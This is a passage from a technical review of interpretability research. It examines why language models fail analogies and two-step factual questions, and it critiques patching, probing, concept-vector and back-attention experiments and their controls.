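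The disagreement tends to be small when the two prompts are nearly identical. On a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two directions gave almost identical rankings of the attention heads in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Replacing the vector for "as" with a name's vector is a large change, so the reverse experiment may not mirror the repair.

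### What else a new first pair changes

The old and new pairs both have the relation "author of", so the swap only replaces one example of that relation with another. The new names may be more familiar or break into fewer tokens. If the model had wrongly answered "Jane Austen", the swap also removes that name from the prompt, which could correct the answer without changing how well the model encodes the relation.

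The choice of relations makes the repairs harder to interpret. If the answer must be a language, "Mexico" leaves little doubt about which one. If it must be a real person's name, the title of a novel points strongly to the author. The new pair may therefore help by making the type of answer clearer, which requires only attributive information. "Composer of" can be more demanding, because a film also has a director and a person's name could refer to either, but Lee and colleagues do not report the repairs separately for each relation.

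A random draw could even put the answer into the prompt. Many countries share an official language, so a failed item about Mexico might receive the pair "Spain is to Spanish", and the model would then only have to repeat a word. Lee and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such pairs or repeated their check for shortcuts on the new combinations.

They also report no baseline for how often replacing the first pair with any other pair corrects an answer. The models would presumably solve some failed items with almost any other first pair, and testing pairs from other failed analogies would show how many. In every model, the new pairs corrected a smaller share of failed items than the share the model solved in the full filtered set, even though the new pairs came from analogies the model had solved. For Gemma the difference is less than five percentage points.

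The experiment also covers only analogies the model failed, so it can show gains but not losses. Lee and colleagues do not report how often solved analogies become wrong when they exchange first pairs. If many did, the swap would mostly be changing which items the model gets right rather than how many.

Comparing the repairs with the earlier readouts would also help test whether poor encoding causes these failures. If it does, new pairs should help most where Patchscopes could not recover the relation from the original second entity, and little where a relation such as "author of" was already readable. Lee and colleagues collected both kinds of data but do not report this comparison.

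### Disturbance and the choice of layers

The link copy replaces the vector at "as" with another one. Blocking the link often changed failed answers, so the original vector may have carried misleading information. If so, removing it might be enough to repair the answer, whatever replaces it. The knockout experiment could have partly resolved this if Lee and colleagues had counted how often blocking the link made the answer correct.

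A patch can also seem to repair an answer just by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that indiscriminate damage tends to weaken a model's leading answer. On a failed analogy, the leading answer is wrong, and the correct one may be a close second. If "George Orwell" is just behind "Jane Austen", a patch that slightly weakens "Jane Austen" would correct the answer without conveying any relation.

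Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, give some idea of how large this effect might be. They copied vectors from a model's written-out solutions to school mathematics problems into a run in which the model had to answer at once. Of the copies that produced the right answer, 20.7 per cent still did so when the vectors were replaced with random ones of the same length. If the same proportion held for Gemma's link copy, about 8 of the 38 percentage points would not depend on what the vector contained. The tasks differ too much for this to be an estimate, but Lee and colleagues report no control with a random vector or with a vector from the wrong relation.

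The search over layers inflates the result further. The Qwen model has 48 layers to patch from and 48 to patch into, which gives 48 × 48 = 2,304 combinations, and Lee and colleagues report the best one on the same items they used to find it. *PatchLens* describes sweeps over layers, positions and prompts as standard research practice, but Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish such exploratory work from tests that confirm its findings. Lee and colleagues' main result is the exploratory figure.

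The size of the inflation depends on the number of items, which Lee and colleagues do not give for the three relations. It also depends on the number of independent attempts, which is far smaller than the 2,304 combinations because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. Suppose 100 failures remained and every combination truly corrected 25 per cent of them. Each estimate would have a standard error of about 4.3 points, and the best of fifty independent estimates would average about 35 per cent. With 400 failures, the best would average about 30 per cent.

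Lee and colleagues used one combination for all of a model's items, which inflated the figures much less than choosing the best patch for each item would have. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, over 99 per cent of the problems had at least one patch that worked, but even at the best single layer only about a third of the patches succeeded.

The remedy is to choose the layers on some of the items and measure the repair rate on the others. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* does this over 200 different splits to validate its patching results.

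### Illusions that do and do not apply

Some of the best-known problems with patching concern methods that learn which part of a vector to copy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a learned direction can combine a component that has no effect on the output with one that is normally dormant but can affect it. The patch then changes the answer through a pathway the model was not using. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) write in *Whose Effect Is It?* that training a method to produce larger effects can also make part of a vector appear more influential than the whole. They recommend using whole-vector copying as the reference because it involves no learning.

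Lee and colleagues copied whole vectors, so these objections do not apply directly. Still, picking the layer combination with the highest gain also favors larger effects, though much less flexibly than training does. Whole-vector copying is a good reference when the vector goes into the same layer and position in another run, but a vector from "Doyle" placed at "as" in a different layer is somewhere the model would never normally encounter it.

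*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push vectors outside their natural range, which can be harmless or can activate hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for signs of such pathways in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on individual neurons being outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on one grammar task, but only for a learned method deliberately kept away from the model's main signal. Their check can miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within the normal range, and they did not test copies between different positions.

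Hidden pathways are therefore possible here, but the evidence doesn't suggest they are common. The lack of a control for disturbance is a more serious weakness.

### A control for the relation

Agarwal's experiments include controls that would also work well for analogies. To test whether a patch carried a relation or an answer, he copied the vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France. The model would output "French" if it applied the patched relation to France, and "Japanese" if it copied the answer. At the best layer for each model, 79 to 86 per cent of the outputs followed the relation and at most 11 per cent copied the answer. Random vectors produced one of the predicted changes in under 1 per cent of cases, so simply disturbing the model does not explain the result.

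For a failed analogy that ends in *1984*, the equivalent is to write different vectors over "as" and compare the answers:

| Vector written over "as" | If the relation does the work | If attributes of the name do the work | If any disturbance will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doyle", after "The Sign of Four is to" | "George Orwell" often | "George Orwell" often | "George Orwell" sometimes |
| "Doyle", from the name on its own | "George Orwell" rarely | "George Orwell" often | "George Orwell" sometimes |
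| "Elliot", after "Persuasion is to" | "Winston Smith" often | "Winston Smith" often | "George Orwell" sometimes |
| A random vector of the same length | "George Orwell" rarely | "George Orwell" rarely | "George Orwell" sometimes |

Each kind of vector should get its own full search over layers, because even random vectors will have a best combination out of 2,304. More generally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same method to a randomised version of the model and comparing the results.

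The vector from Anne Elliot's name would provide the best evidence that the repairs aren't just an effect of general damage to the model's processing. Such damage might let "George Orwell" overtake a wrong answer, but there is no particular reason it would produce "Winston Smith". The vector from Conan Doyle's name on its own would help separate the relation from the attributes, because it identifies a novelist without linking him to any book in the prompt.

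## Story analogies and attention heads: whether relations are held in abstract form

Two analogous stories can have almost nothing in common except the relation, whereas the names in a word-pair analogy reveal much of it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one person misses a train but runs into a dear friend, and another gets injured but comes back stronger. In both stories, a misfortune leads to something good. To match them reliably, a model presumably needs to represent that relation in a form that doesn't depend on trains or injuries.

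### Telling analogous stories from similar-sounding ones

Lee and colleagues tested models on 360 multiple-choice questions from StoryAnalogy, a published dataset. The task is to pick the story analogous to a source story. The researchers removed two random stories from each question's original options, leaving the analogous story and a distractor whose nouns resemble those of the source. They posed each question twice, with the options swapped, and counted it as solved only if the model chose the analogous story both times. Random guessing would solve a quarter of the questions. Llama-2-13B-chat solved 150 (42 per cent), Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 197 (55 per cent) and Gemma-2-9B-it 219 (61 per cent).

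On some of the failed questions, the model chose the distractor in both orders. On others, it chose the target in only one order, which may reflect a preference for the first or second option more than trouble with the relation.

The first experiment used linear probes on attention heads. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head reads from earlier positions and adds its own vector to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues gave the model a source story followed by either the target or the distractor, and recorded each head's output at the final token. For each head, they trained a probe to distinguish source-target pairs from source-distractor pairs and tested it on held-out pairs. In the Qwen model, accuracy was somewhat above chance in the early layers and averaged 82.9 per cent in layers 20 to 30 of 48.

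Lee and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent analogical structure separately from lexical similarity. But the targets share few entities with the source, while the distractors have similar nouns, so a probe could do well by detecting noun similarity alone. The late rise in accuracy is some evidence against this, since a model can detect repeated words in its lower layers, although comparing the vocabulary of two whole stories may require later layers. The random stories they discarded would make a good control. Most of them presumably share few nouns with the source and are not analogous to it, so a probe that could separate them from the targets would have to use something other than shared vocabulary.

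These probes also differ from the earlier Patchscopes readouts in that they read the outputs of attention heads rather than the residual stream. The stream adds many outputs together, so information in one head's output may be hard to recover from it, while information spread over many heads may be readable from the sum but not from any single head. Even if accuracy falls in the heads of the upper layers, the stream may still contain what earlier heads wrote into it. Lee and colleagues trained the probes on solved and failed questions together, so the 82.9 per cent doesn't show whether the information was missing when the model failed.

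### The Mutual Alignment Score

Their second experiment does compare solved and failed questions. Psychologists describe analogy as structural alignment, in which each element of one situation corresponds to one element of the other. Lee and colleagues measure something similar with a Mutual Alignment Score, computed separately at each layer. They take the vector of every token in the source story and every token in a candidate story, and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two tokens form a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar token. With m tokens in the source and n in the candidate, the score is:

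score = number of mutual best matches / min(m, n)

In one of their examples, "water" in the source matches "air" in the target, and "house" matches "lungs". Suppose each story had only three tokens, with these invented similarities:

| Source token | "air" | "throat" | "lungs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "water" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "pipes" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "house" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

"Water" and "air" are each most similar to the other, so they match. "House" and "lungs" match in the same way. "Pipes" is also most similar to "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so "pipes" has no match. The score is 2/3. If the distractor scored 1/3 against the same source, the difference would be 1/3 in the target's favour.

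On solved questions, the target scored higher than the distractor across the layers, with the largest difference in the middle ones. On failed questions, the difference was much smaller and the distractor scored higher in most layers, although the target still scored slightly higher in the middle ones.

Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model failing to identify the intended structure, which would fit a missing relation. But the small lead in the middle layers on failed questions suggests that some of the correct alignment may have been present, and that the distractor's similar vocabulary outweighed it. The lead is an average over many questions, so it could reflect weak alignment on all of them or strong alignment on a few.

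The score also doesn't measure relations directly. "Water" may match "air" because both are substances that flow, which is an attribute they share and not a relation. Showing that the model aligned the relation would require testing whether it links "water" to "house" in the same way as "air" to "lungs". The difference between solved and failed questions could also come from the stories themselves. If the target already scores higher in the lowest layers, where the vectors represent little more than the words, the stories in the solved questions may simply be worded more alike. Lee and colleagues did not alter the alignment to see whether the model's choice changed, so their result is a correlation.

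### Concept vectors and function vectors

Experiments with simpler relations can separate the relation from its wording more cleanly. Wang (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found vectors at the last position of a factual prompt that affect only which relation the answer follows, and transplanted them into other prompts. Such a vector may still depend on how the prompt expressed the relation. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for representations that don't. They call a representation f of a prompt x abstract if it stays the same under every change t that preserves the relation, such as a change of language:

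f(t(x)) = f(x)

Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B received prompts containing several worked examples and a new word, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". The relations were antonym, category (as in "table → furniture") and translation. Each appeared in two open-ended formats, in different languages, and one multiple-choice format.

They started from the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. To build one, researchers use activation patching to find the attention heads that affect the answer. They scramble the examples in a prompt ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean →") so that the paired words are no longer antonyms, then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts. If this raises the probability of the correct antonym, "dirty", that head contributes to the task. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the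 largest effects. Adding an antonym function vector to a model's hidden state as it processes the bare prompt "fast:" can make it answer "slow".

Opiełka and colleagues selected heads for concept vectors differently, using representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience. They recorded each head's output at the final token of every prompt and calculated how similar each pair of outputs was. They compared these similarities with an ideal pattern, in which a pair of prompts gets 1 if they have the same relation and 0 otherwise, whatever their format. A head scores well if its output for an English antonym prompt is more similar to its output for a multiple-choice antonym prompt than to its output for an English category prompt. The concept vector is the sum of the three best-scoring heads' outputs.

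The two kinds of vector grouped the prompts differently. Function vectors for open-ended prompts grouped by relation in both languages, but those for multiple-choice prompts were all similar, whether the prompt asked for an antonym or a category. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so they are only approximately abstract.

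In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson extended their earlier work to seven relations and four models. They found that the two methods select largely different heads, though in similar layers. In each model, the two methods' top 20 heads had at most four in common. Patching between formats, for example from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, still identified the function-vector heads.

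Their steering experiment shows what each vector carries. They mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations in one prompt, ending with "salty". Without intervention, Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. They then added antonym vectors taken from different formats and recorded which token gained the most probability:

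| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector therefore encodes something like "antonym, answered in this format", while the concept vector is closer to "antonym" alone. But the concept vector works only when the relation is already in the prompt. In the 2025 experiments, when the prompt contained no examples, Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly 58 per cent of the time with function vectors and 2 per cent with concept vectors.

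A relation could therefore be present in one form and missing in another. A readout might find "antonym" in the concept-vector heads while the function-vector heads lack what the model needs to produce an answer. Inserting the abstract relation would then do little, because the model is missing a different kind of relational information. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect a relation that the function-vector heads then apply, or may be a backup that plays no part in the usual computation. Their experiments don't show which is correct.

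### Correct relation, wrong answer

Opiełka and colleagues also compared concept vectors on 168 open-ended prompts that the model answered correctly and 132 that it answered incorrectly. They found that the vector can represent the right relation even when the answer is wrong. This is direct evidence that a wrong answer doesn't always mean the relation is missing.

Opiełka and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about the failed word-pair analogies. The models may have recognised that the relation was translation without knowing the word in the other language, whereas Lee and colleagues had filtered out such missing facts. Many words also have more than one antonym, but the scoring accepted only the expected one, so a model that answered "filthy" instead of "dirty" would be marked wrong even though it had applied the relation correctly. Opiełka and colleagues mention uncertainty about particular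 items and ambiguous answers as possible causes of the errors. They report the result as patterns of similarity and don't count how many of the 132 wrong answers came with a correct concept vector.

The number of examples also matters. These prompts had five, while a word-pair analogy has only its first pair as an example. Opiełka and colleagues varied the number in Llama-3.1-70B. With one example, the concept vectors grouped mainly by surface format. The largest change came with the second example, after which the vectors began to group by relation. Average accuracy rose along with this grouping up to about five examples.

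This supports the missing-relation account for analogies with a single first pair, because one example may often be too little for the model to form an abstract relation. But extra examples also clarify the expected format and rule out competing relations, and either effect could raise accuracy without improving the concept vector. A direct test would add a second pair, such as "Emma is to Jane Austen" or "Dracula is to Bram Stoker", to the failed word-pair analogies and check whether the relation becomes readable on the same items the model then solves.

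### "Next" and "previous"

Opiełka and colleagues found no abstract representation of two other relations, "next" and "previous". They tested these relations in three forms. One used familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday". The other two used short rows of symbols with letters or words among them, where the model had to find the item just after or just before an asterisk. No head scored above 0.16 for grouping these prompts by relation, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for antonym, category and translation. The score can't reach 1 because the ideal pattern contains only zeros and ones. With equal numbers of prompts per relation, the ceiling is about 0.82 for three relations and 0.87 for two, so the best scores were near the ceiling for antonym, category and translation but far below it for "next" and "previous".

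Llama-3.1-70B nevertheless answered 98 per cent of the list items and 62 per cent of the asterisk items correctly. A model can therefore solve relational problems without representing the relation in one abstract form, perhaps by using a separate method for each format.

Opiełka and colleagues argue that this hurts performance when the task changes. They used letter-string puzzles, in which "abc" becomes "abd" and the model must change "ghi" in the same way, to "ghj". The model solved 35 per cent of the puzzles with the normal alphabet, 10 per cent after two letters had swapped places, and none with ten or twenty letters out of place. The vectors for these puzzles clustered separately from those for the other "next" tasks.

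Here a missing abstract relation does coincide with failure, but the evidence is limited. Each alphabet had only 20 prompts, so 35 per cent means seven correct answers. The model also did badly with the normal alphabet, which suggests that the puzzles are hard for reasons beyond the concept of "next". Finding the day after Monday requires recalling a list, while finding the letter to the right of an asterisk requires locating something in the prompt, so the two may not involve the same relation. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only linear representations, so the models may encode "next" in a form it misses.

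### The same rule in different words

With rules about repetition, researchers don't have to decide whether two relations are the same. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA, which can appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". They built two sets of sequences from vocabularies with no words in common, so shared words can't explain any resemblance between the model's vectors for the two sets.

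They trained linear probes on sequences from one vocabulary to identify which of six four-word patterns a prompt followed, then tested them on sequences from the other. Each prompt had two complete examples and the first three words of a third. To find out what each layer contributes, they gave the probes only what that layer added to the residual stream.

The probes identified the pattern best in the middle layers. Probes for the last word's identity did worse at similar depths. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these layers turn information about particular words into information about the rule. Similarity between the two sets of vectors also rose in the middle layers, but the patterns used to measure it had different lengths, which could account for part of the resemblance. The probe experiment used patterns of equal length.

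Even so, the three words at the end of the prompt narrow the six possible patterns to two. AABA and AABB both begin with AAB, and the other four patterns also form two pairs, each with the same arrangement of first three words. A probe that detected only the form of the unfinished sequence could therefore choose correctly half the time, compared with one time in six by chance. Only accuracy above 50 per cent would show that the vectors also contain what the model inferred from the two examples. Zhang and colleagues plot the accuracies by layer and describe the trend, but they give no figures in the text.

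They then removed parts of the model while it worked on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Skipping a middle layer changed the later layers' computations more than skipping an outer one. They also estimated how much each attention head combines information with other heads and how much it preserves existing information. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when they removed the combining heads first, fell moderately when they removed heads at random, and changed least when they removed the preserving heads first.

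These ablations show that the middle of the network matters for mathematics, but not that the models use the rule representations. Zhang and colleagues chose the heads by a criterion unrelated to the rules and measured the effect on a different task. To test whether the models use the rule representations, they could remove the one the probe identifies as "ABBA" and check whether the model still completes "oil pig pig" with "oil". The same broad pattern appeared in five models, so the middle layers are a reasonable place to look for abstract relations. But the experiments didn't compare right and wrong completions, so they support neither side on why models fail.

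### Relations that linear probes read poorly

How well a probe recovers a relation also depends on which vectors it receives. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, compared several choices of vector in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model fill in the blanks in ordinary sentences, such as one about the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and mother of Tiger Shroff, and took the vectors just before it would write the second name. The probe chose among five relations after seeing five examples of each, so chance accuracy was 20 per cent.

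The probe was most accurate, at about 90 to 91 per cent, when it received the separate contributions of the attention heads. When it received the attention state at the same point without the heads separated, accuracy was 75 to 87 per cent. A relation may thus be harder to read after the model has combined the heads' contributions. Accuracy dropped to about 65 per cent when the probe received only what the heads had brought directly from the first name. Words in the sentences such as "mother of" presumably supply much of the remaining information. A word-pair analogy has no such words, so the model has to work out the relation from the names.

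When probes had to choose among 16 relations, their results varied greatly by relation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's identifications that are correct with the share of cases it finds, was 99 per cent for "constellation" and 40 per cent for "part of". Probes were less precise for relations that can have many different objects and for relations whose entity pairs are often connected in other ways. Popovič and Färber suggest that the model may store several relations between the same two entities in overlapping directions. A linear probe would then confuse those relations, even if the model could still pick the right answer.

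For a pair with several true relations, such as *Avatar 3* and James Cameron, a probe might fail to identify "director of" because the vector also contains "writer of" and "producer of". Popovič and Färber present this as one possible explanation of a correlation, and they haven't tested it with interventions. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that part-whole relations also fit a linear description poorly in three older or smaller models of word meaning, so the difficulty with "part of" isn't specific to one experiment.

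Probe results may also depend on how common the entities are in the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent a relation more linearly when its terms are frequent in the training data, or at least that researchers find the linear form more easily. A weak probe reading for an analogy between obscure works may therefore mean only that the model represents the relation nonlinearly. Comparing solved and failed analogies whose entities are about equally common would reduce this problem, but it requires a model with searchable training data.

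## Two-step factual questions: information that arrives late or is outweighed

To complete "Mozart's mother's spouse is", a model has to retrieve two facts: Mozart's mother was Maria Anna Mozart, and her husband was Leopold Mozart. Maria is the intermediate, or bridge, entity. Her name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a model that answers in a single pass has to identify her within its layers. As with the filtered analogies, models often get such questions wrong even though they can recall each fact separately.

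Early attempts to repair these failures supplied the intermediate entity from outside. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) describes memory injection, which adds a vector for the entity to the model's attention output while it processes the question. One example adds "The Great Barrier Reef" at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. Injections raised the probability of the right answer by up to 424 per cent in relative terms, which would turn a probability of 2 per cent into about 10.5 per cent.

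Memory injection requires the experimenter to know the entity in advance, and its success doesn't show that the entity was missing. An extra copy of "Maria" could also help if the model's own copy formed too late. Telling these cases apart requires looking for Maria on the failed questions and trying more specific repairs:

| Explanation | Where "Maria" should be readable on failed questions | What should correct the answer |
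|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nowhere | Supplying a vector for Maria from outside |
| Late | Only at higher layers than on solved questions | Moving the model's own vector to a lower layer |
| Outweighed | At the final position, with a higher score than "Leopold" | Weakening whatever promotes "Maria" in the upper layers |

### Finding the intermediate entity

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Hopping Too Late* that the information arrives too late. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, with the relations before the name, as in "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is". They discarded questions that a model could still answer without the name or without the inner relation ("The spouse of Mozart is"). They counted a question as failed only if the model answered both single-step questions correctly and the combined one incorrectly.

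They then used Patchscopes to look for the intermediate entity in the vector at "Mozart". The table gives the share of questions for which they found it and the average layer where it first appeared.

| Model | Layers | Found, solved questions | Found, failed questions | First layer, solved | First layer, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
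| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

A missing entity cannot explain most of these failures. In three of the six models, Patchscopes found the entity about as often on failed questions as on solved ones. The largest gap was 15 percentage points, in Llama 2 7B. Patchscopes also misses the entity on many questions the models answer correctly, so a miss on a failed question is weak evidence that the entity is absent.

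Biran and colleagues propose that the model sometimes identifies the intermediate entity too late. For example, if a model stores facts about Maria only in layers 7 to 20 but doesn't identify her until layer 25, it can no longer look up her husband.

The averages give this only modest support. The entity appeared later on failed questions in four models and slightly earlier in the other two. The largest delay was three layers, in Llama 3 8B, which still left about 20 layers for the spouse lookup. A smaller group of very late cases could be lost in an average, and the averages exclude every question on which Patchscopes never found the entity.

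Biran and colleagues also report that information tends to move from "Mozart" to the final "is" at lower layers on failed questions than on successful ones, perhaps before the model has finished looking up the mother. Part of their evidence comes from attention knockout, with the same looser criterion for failed questions as in the analogy study. The looser criterion alone could make the transfer seem to start earlier on those questions.

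### Copying a late vector back

To test more directly whether information arrives late, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. They ran the question once and saved a vector from one layer, then ran the same question again and wrote that vector into the same position at a lower layer. This let the model apply the intervening layers to it a second time. They tried this separately at the name ("Mozart") and at the final "is".

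| Model | Failed questions corrected at the name | Failed questions corrected at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching adds no information from outside the run, so the model failed these questions even though it could compute the answers from information it already had. This is stronger evidence against missing knowledge as the cause of the failures than memory injection provides.

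However, the search over layers can inflate these figures more than it did for the link copy, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. If each copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the attempts were independent, about 39 per cent of the questions would count as corrected. The attempts are not independent, and only a control with random vectors would show how many corrections are accidental. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that only some pairs work and that back-patching would be practical only with a way to choose them in advance.

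They also report that back-patching kept all the solved questions correct. By the same criterion, a question counts as still correct if copying between just one pair of layers leaves the answer intact, so this result doesn't show that the typical copy is harmless.

Only some of the layer results suggest that the information arrived late. At the name in Llama 2 13B, the most successful copies came from the lower layers, where the mother lookup takes place. Running those layers again may complete a lookup that failed the first time, in which case Maria would have been absent until the repair. At the final position, the best copies went from upper layers into lower ones, as we would expect if the information arrived late. In all four Llama models, copying at the final position corrected more questions than copying at the name, so the spouse lookup may fail more often than the mother lookup.

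*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) explains the same repairs differently. It proposes that the lower layers recall candidate answers with varying strength and later processing selects among them. On this account, back-patching helps because it strengthens the recall of "Leopold" in the lower layers, even if the representation of Maria did not form late. Both accounts predict that moving a vector to a lower layer will help, so the success of back-patching alone does not support one over the other.

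Biran and colleagues' data also fit poorly with a strict sequence in one respect. On solved questions in three of the six models, Patchscopes detected the answer at a lower average layer than the intermediate entity, both at the final position. In Llama 3 70B, the averages were 30.7 for the answer and 35.2 for the entity. The two averages cover different sets of questions, but they leave open the possibility that some answers reach the final position without "Maria" ever appearing there.

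### The intermediate entity as a competitor

Sometimes the right answer is also present. Biran and colleagues recovered it from the final position in 33 to 65 per cent of failed questions and 71 to 86 per cent of solved ones. Their test was easy to pass, since they tried every combination of source and destination layer and sampled three continuations for each. A vector containing only "Maria" could also lead the model to mention her husband. Even so, the results suggest that a model may have computed "Leopold" and still preferred another name.

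Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) investigated that competition in *Back Attention*, using the order "Mozart's mother's spouse is", which is harder for models. When the relations come first, the vector at "Mozart" can already contain both. In the possessive order, the vector at "mother" can contain "Maria" but nothing about "spouse", which comes later, so the model has to carry information about Maria forward and look up her husband at "spouse" or the final "is".

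Their method, logit flow, estimates how much each part of the model contributes to the predicted word. It splits the output of every layer into neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. For a neuron that adds v to the vector h, the importance is:

importance(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

Here s is the word the model predicts, and p is the probability that the logit lens assigns to it. A neuron in a lower layer may contribute only by activating neurons in higher layers, so logit flow also measures how strongly each feed-forward neuron activates the 300 most important attention neurons. Adding up the scores by layer and position shows where the prediction comes from.

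Yu and colleagues first applied the method to 889 single-step questions in Llama-2-7B and identified four stages:

| Stage | Position in "Mozart's mother is" | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Entity subject enrichment | "Mozart" | Feed-forward neurons add features of Mozart |
| Entity attribute extraction | "Mozart" | Attention neurons extract those features, including both "Maria" and "Leopold" |
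| Relation subject enrichment | "mother" and "is" | Feed-forward neurons process the features together with the relation |
| Relation attribute extraction | "mother" and "is" | Attention and feed-forward neurons promote the name that fits the relation |

The vector at "Mozart" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father", so the model can choose between the parents only after it reads the relation. According to Yu and colleagues, the parameters that turn a name into features are mainly in layers 7 to 20, and those that combine these features with a relation are in layers 20 to 31. The later range is in roughly the same part of the network as Lee and colleagues' analogy readouts.

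The paper examines 568 two-step questions in which all three entities are people. Llama-2-7B ranked the right answer first in 52.3 per cent of cases, the intermediate entity in 42.4 per cent, and the answer to a question that skips the first relation (here Mozart's own wife, Constanze) in 5.3 per cent. The intermediate entity accounts for almost nine in ten of the errors. The shares add up to 100 per cent, apparently because the comparison includes only these three candidates, so it reveals little about how often the model would give some other wrong name. The paper also doesn't state clearly that the model had learned the second fact in all 568 cases.

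On questions where the model answered "Maria", the position "mother" had a stronger influence than on solved questions. Yu and colleagues explain this by which layers can use the information. The vector at "mother" promotes "Maria" in its upper layers, as it does in the single-step question. In the failed cases, this information reaches the final position at around layer 28, so only layers 28 to 31 can use it to look up Maria's husband. They do raise the score of "Leopold", but the same information raises the score of "Maria" more.

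In this account, the information arrives so late that it activates only part of the spouse lookup, and the intermediate entity scores higher than the result. Yu and colleagues describe their findings as partly consistent with Biran and colleagues' explanation.

The logit-flow comparison can't establish the cause of the failures, because it traces whichever word the model predicted, which is "Maria" on the failed questions and "Leopold" on the solved ones. We would expect "mother" to contribute more to "Maria" whatever the cause. A direct test of competition between the two answers would block the route from "mother" to the final position in the top layers only. If the model then answered "Leopold", it must already have looked him up. If it still didn't give the right answer, weakening "Maria" was not enough, and the spouse lookup had probably failed too.

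### Back attention

Yu and colleagues' repair, back attention, gives the model more computation. Ordinary attention at layer 6 can read only vectors from the same depth, but back attention lets it read vectors from higher layers too. After the model completes a first pass, a small added component selects information from the upper layers and adds it to the input of layer 6, and the model runs again from there.

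They first tested the idea on addition with small models trained from scratch. A one-layer model reached 83.8 per cent accuracy, a two-layer model 92.5 per cent, and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8 per cent. The model with back attention had 56.7 per cent as many parameters as the two-layer model. On this task, then, running the same layer a second time can help about as much as adding a layer.

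They then added back attention to five pretrained models and trained only the new component. On two-step questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, accuracy rose as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9% | 34.6% |

Yu and colleagues chose layer 6 based on an arithmetic experiment with an older Llama model, so picking the best layer for these questions did not inflate their gains, whereas it may have inflated those from back-patching. In the Mozart example, the trained component also worked as they intended, drawing at the final position mainly on the vectors from layers 27 to 30 at "mother".

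However, the gains don't isolate the benefit of access to higher layers, because they compare models without any training on the task to models with a trained component. Training alone may teach a model what kind of answer the questions require, for example that it should not stop at "Maria". In their preprint, Yu and colleagues put the new parameters at only 0.002 per cent of Llama 3 8B's total, which makes large-scale memorisation of answers unlikely but still leaves ample capacity to learn such a rule. A fair control would train an equally small component that reads only from layer 6 or below.

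Even with back attention, every model failed more than half of the questions. Some of those failures may involve facts the models never learned, so the failure rate does not measure how often information still arrives late or is outweighed.

### Longer chains in models trained from scratch

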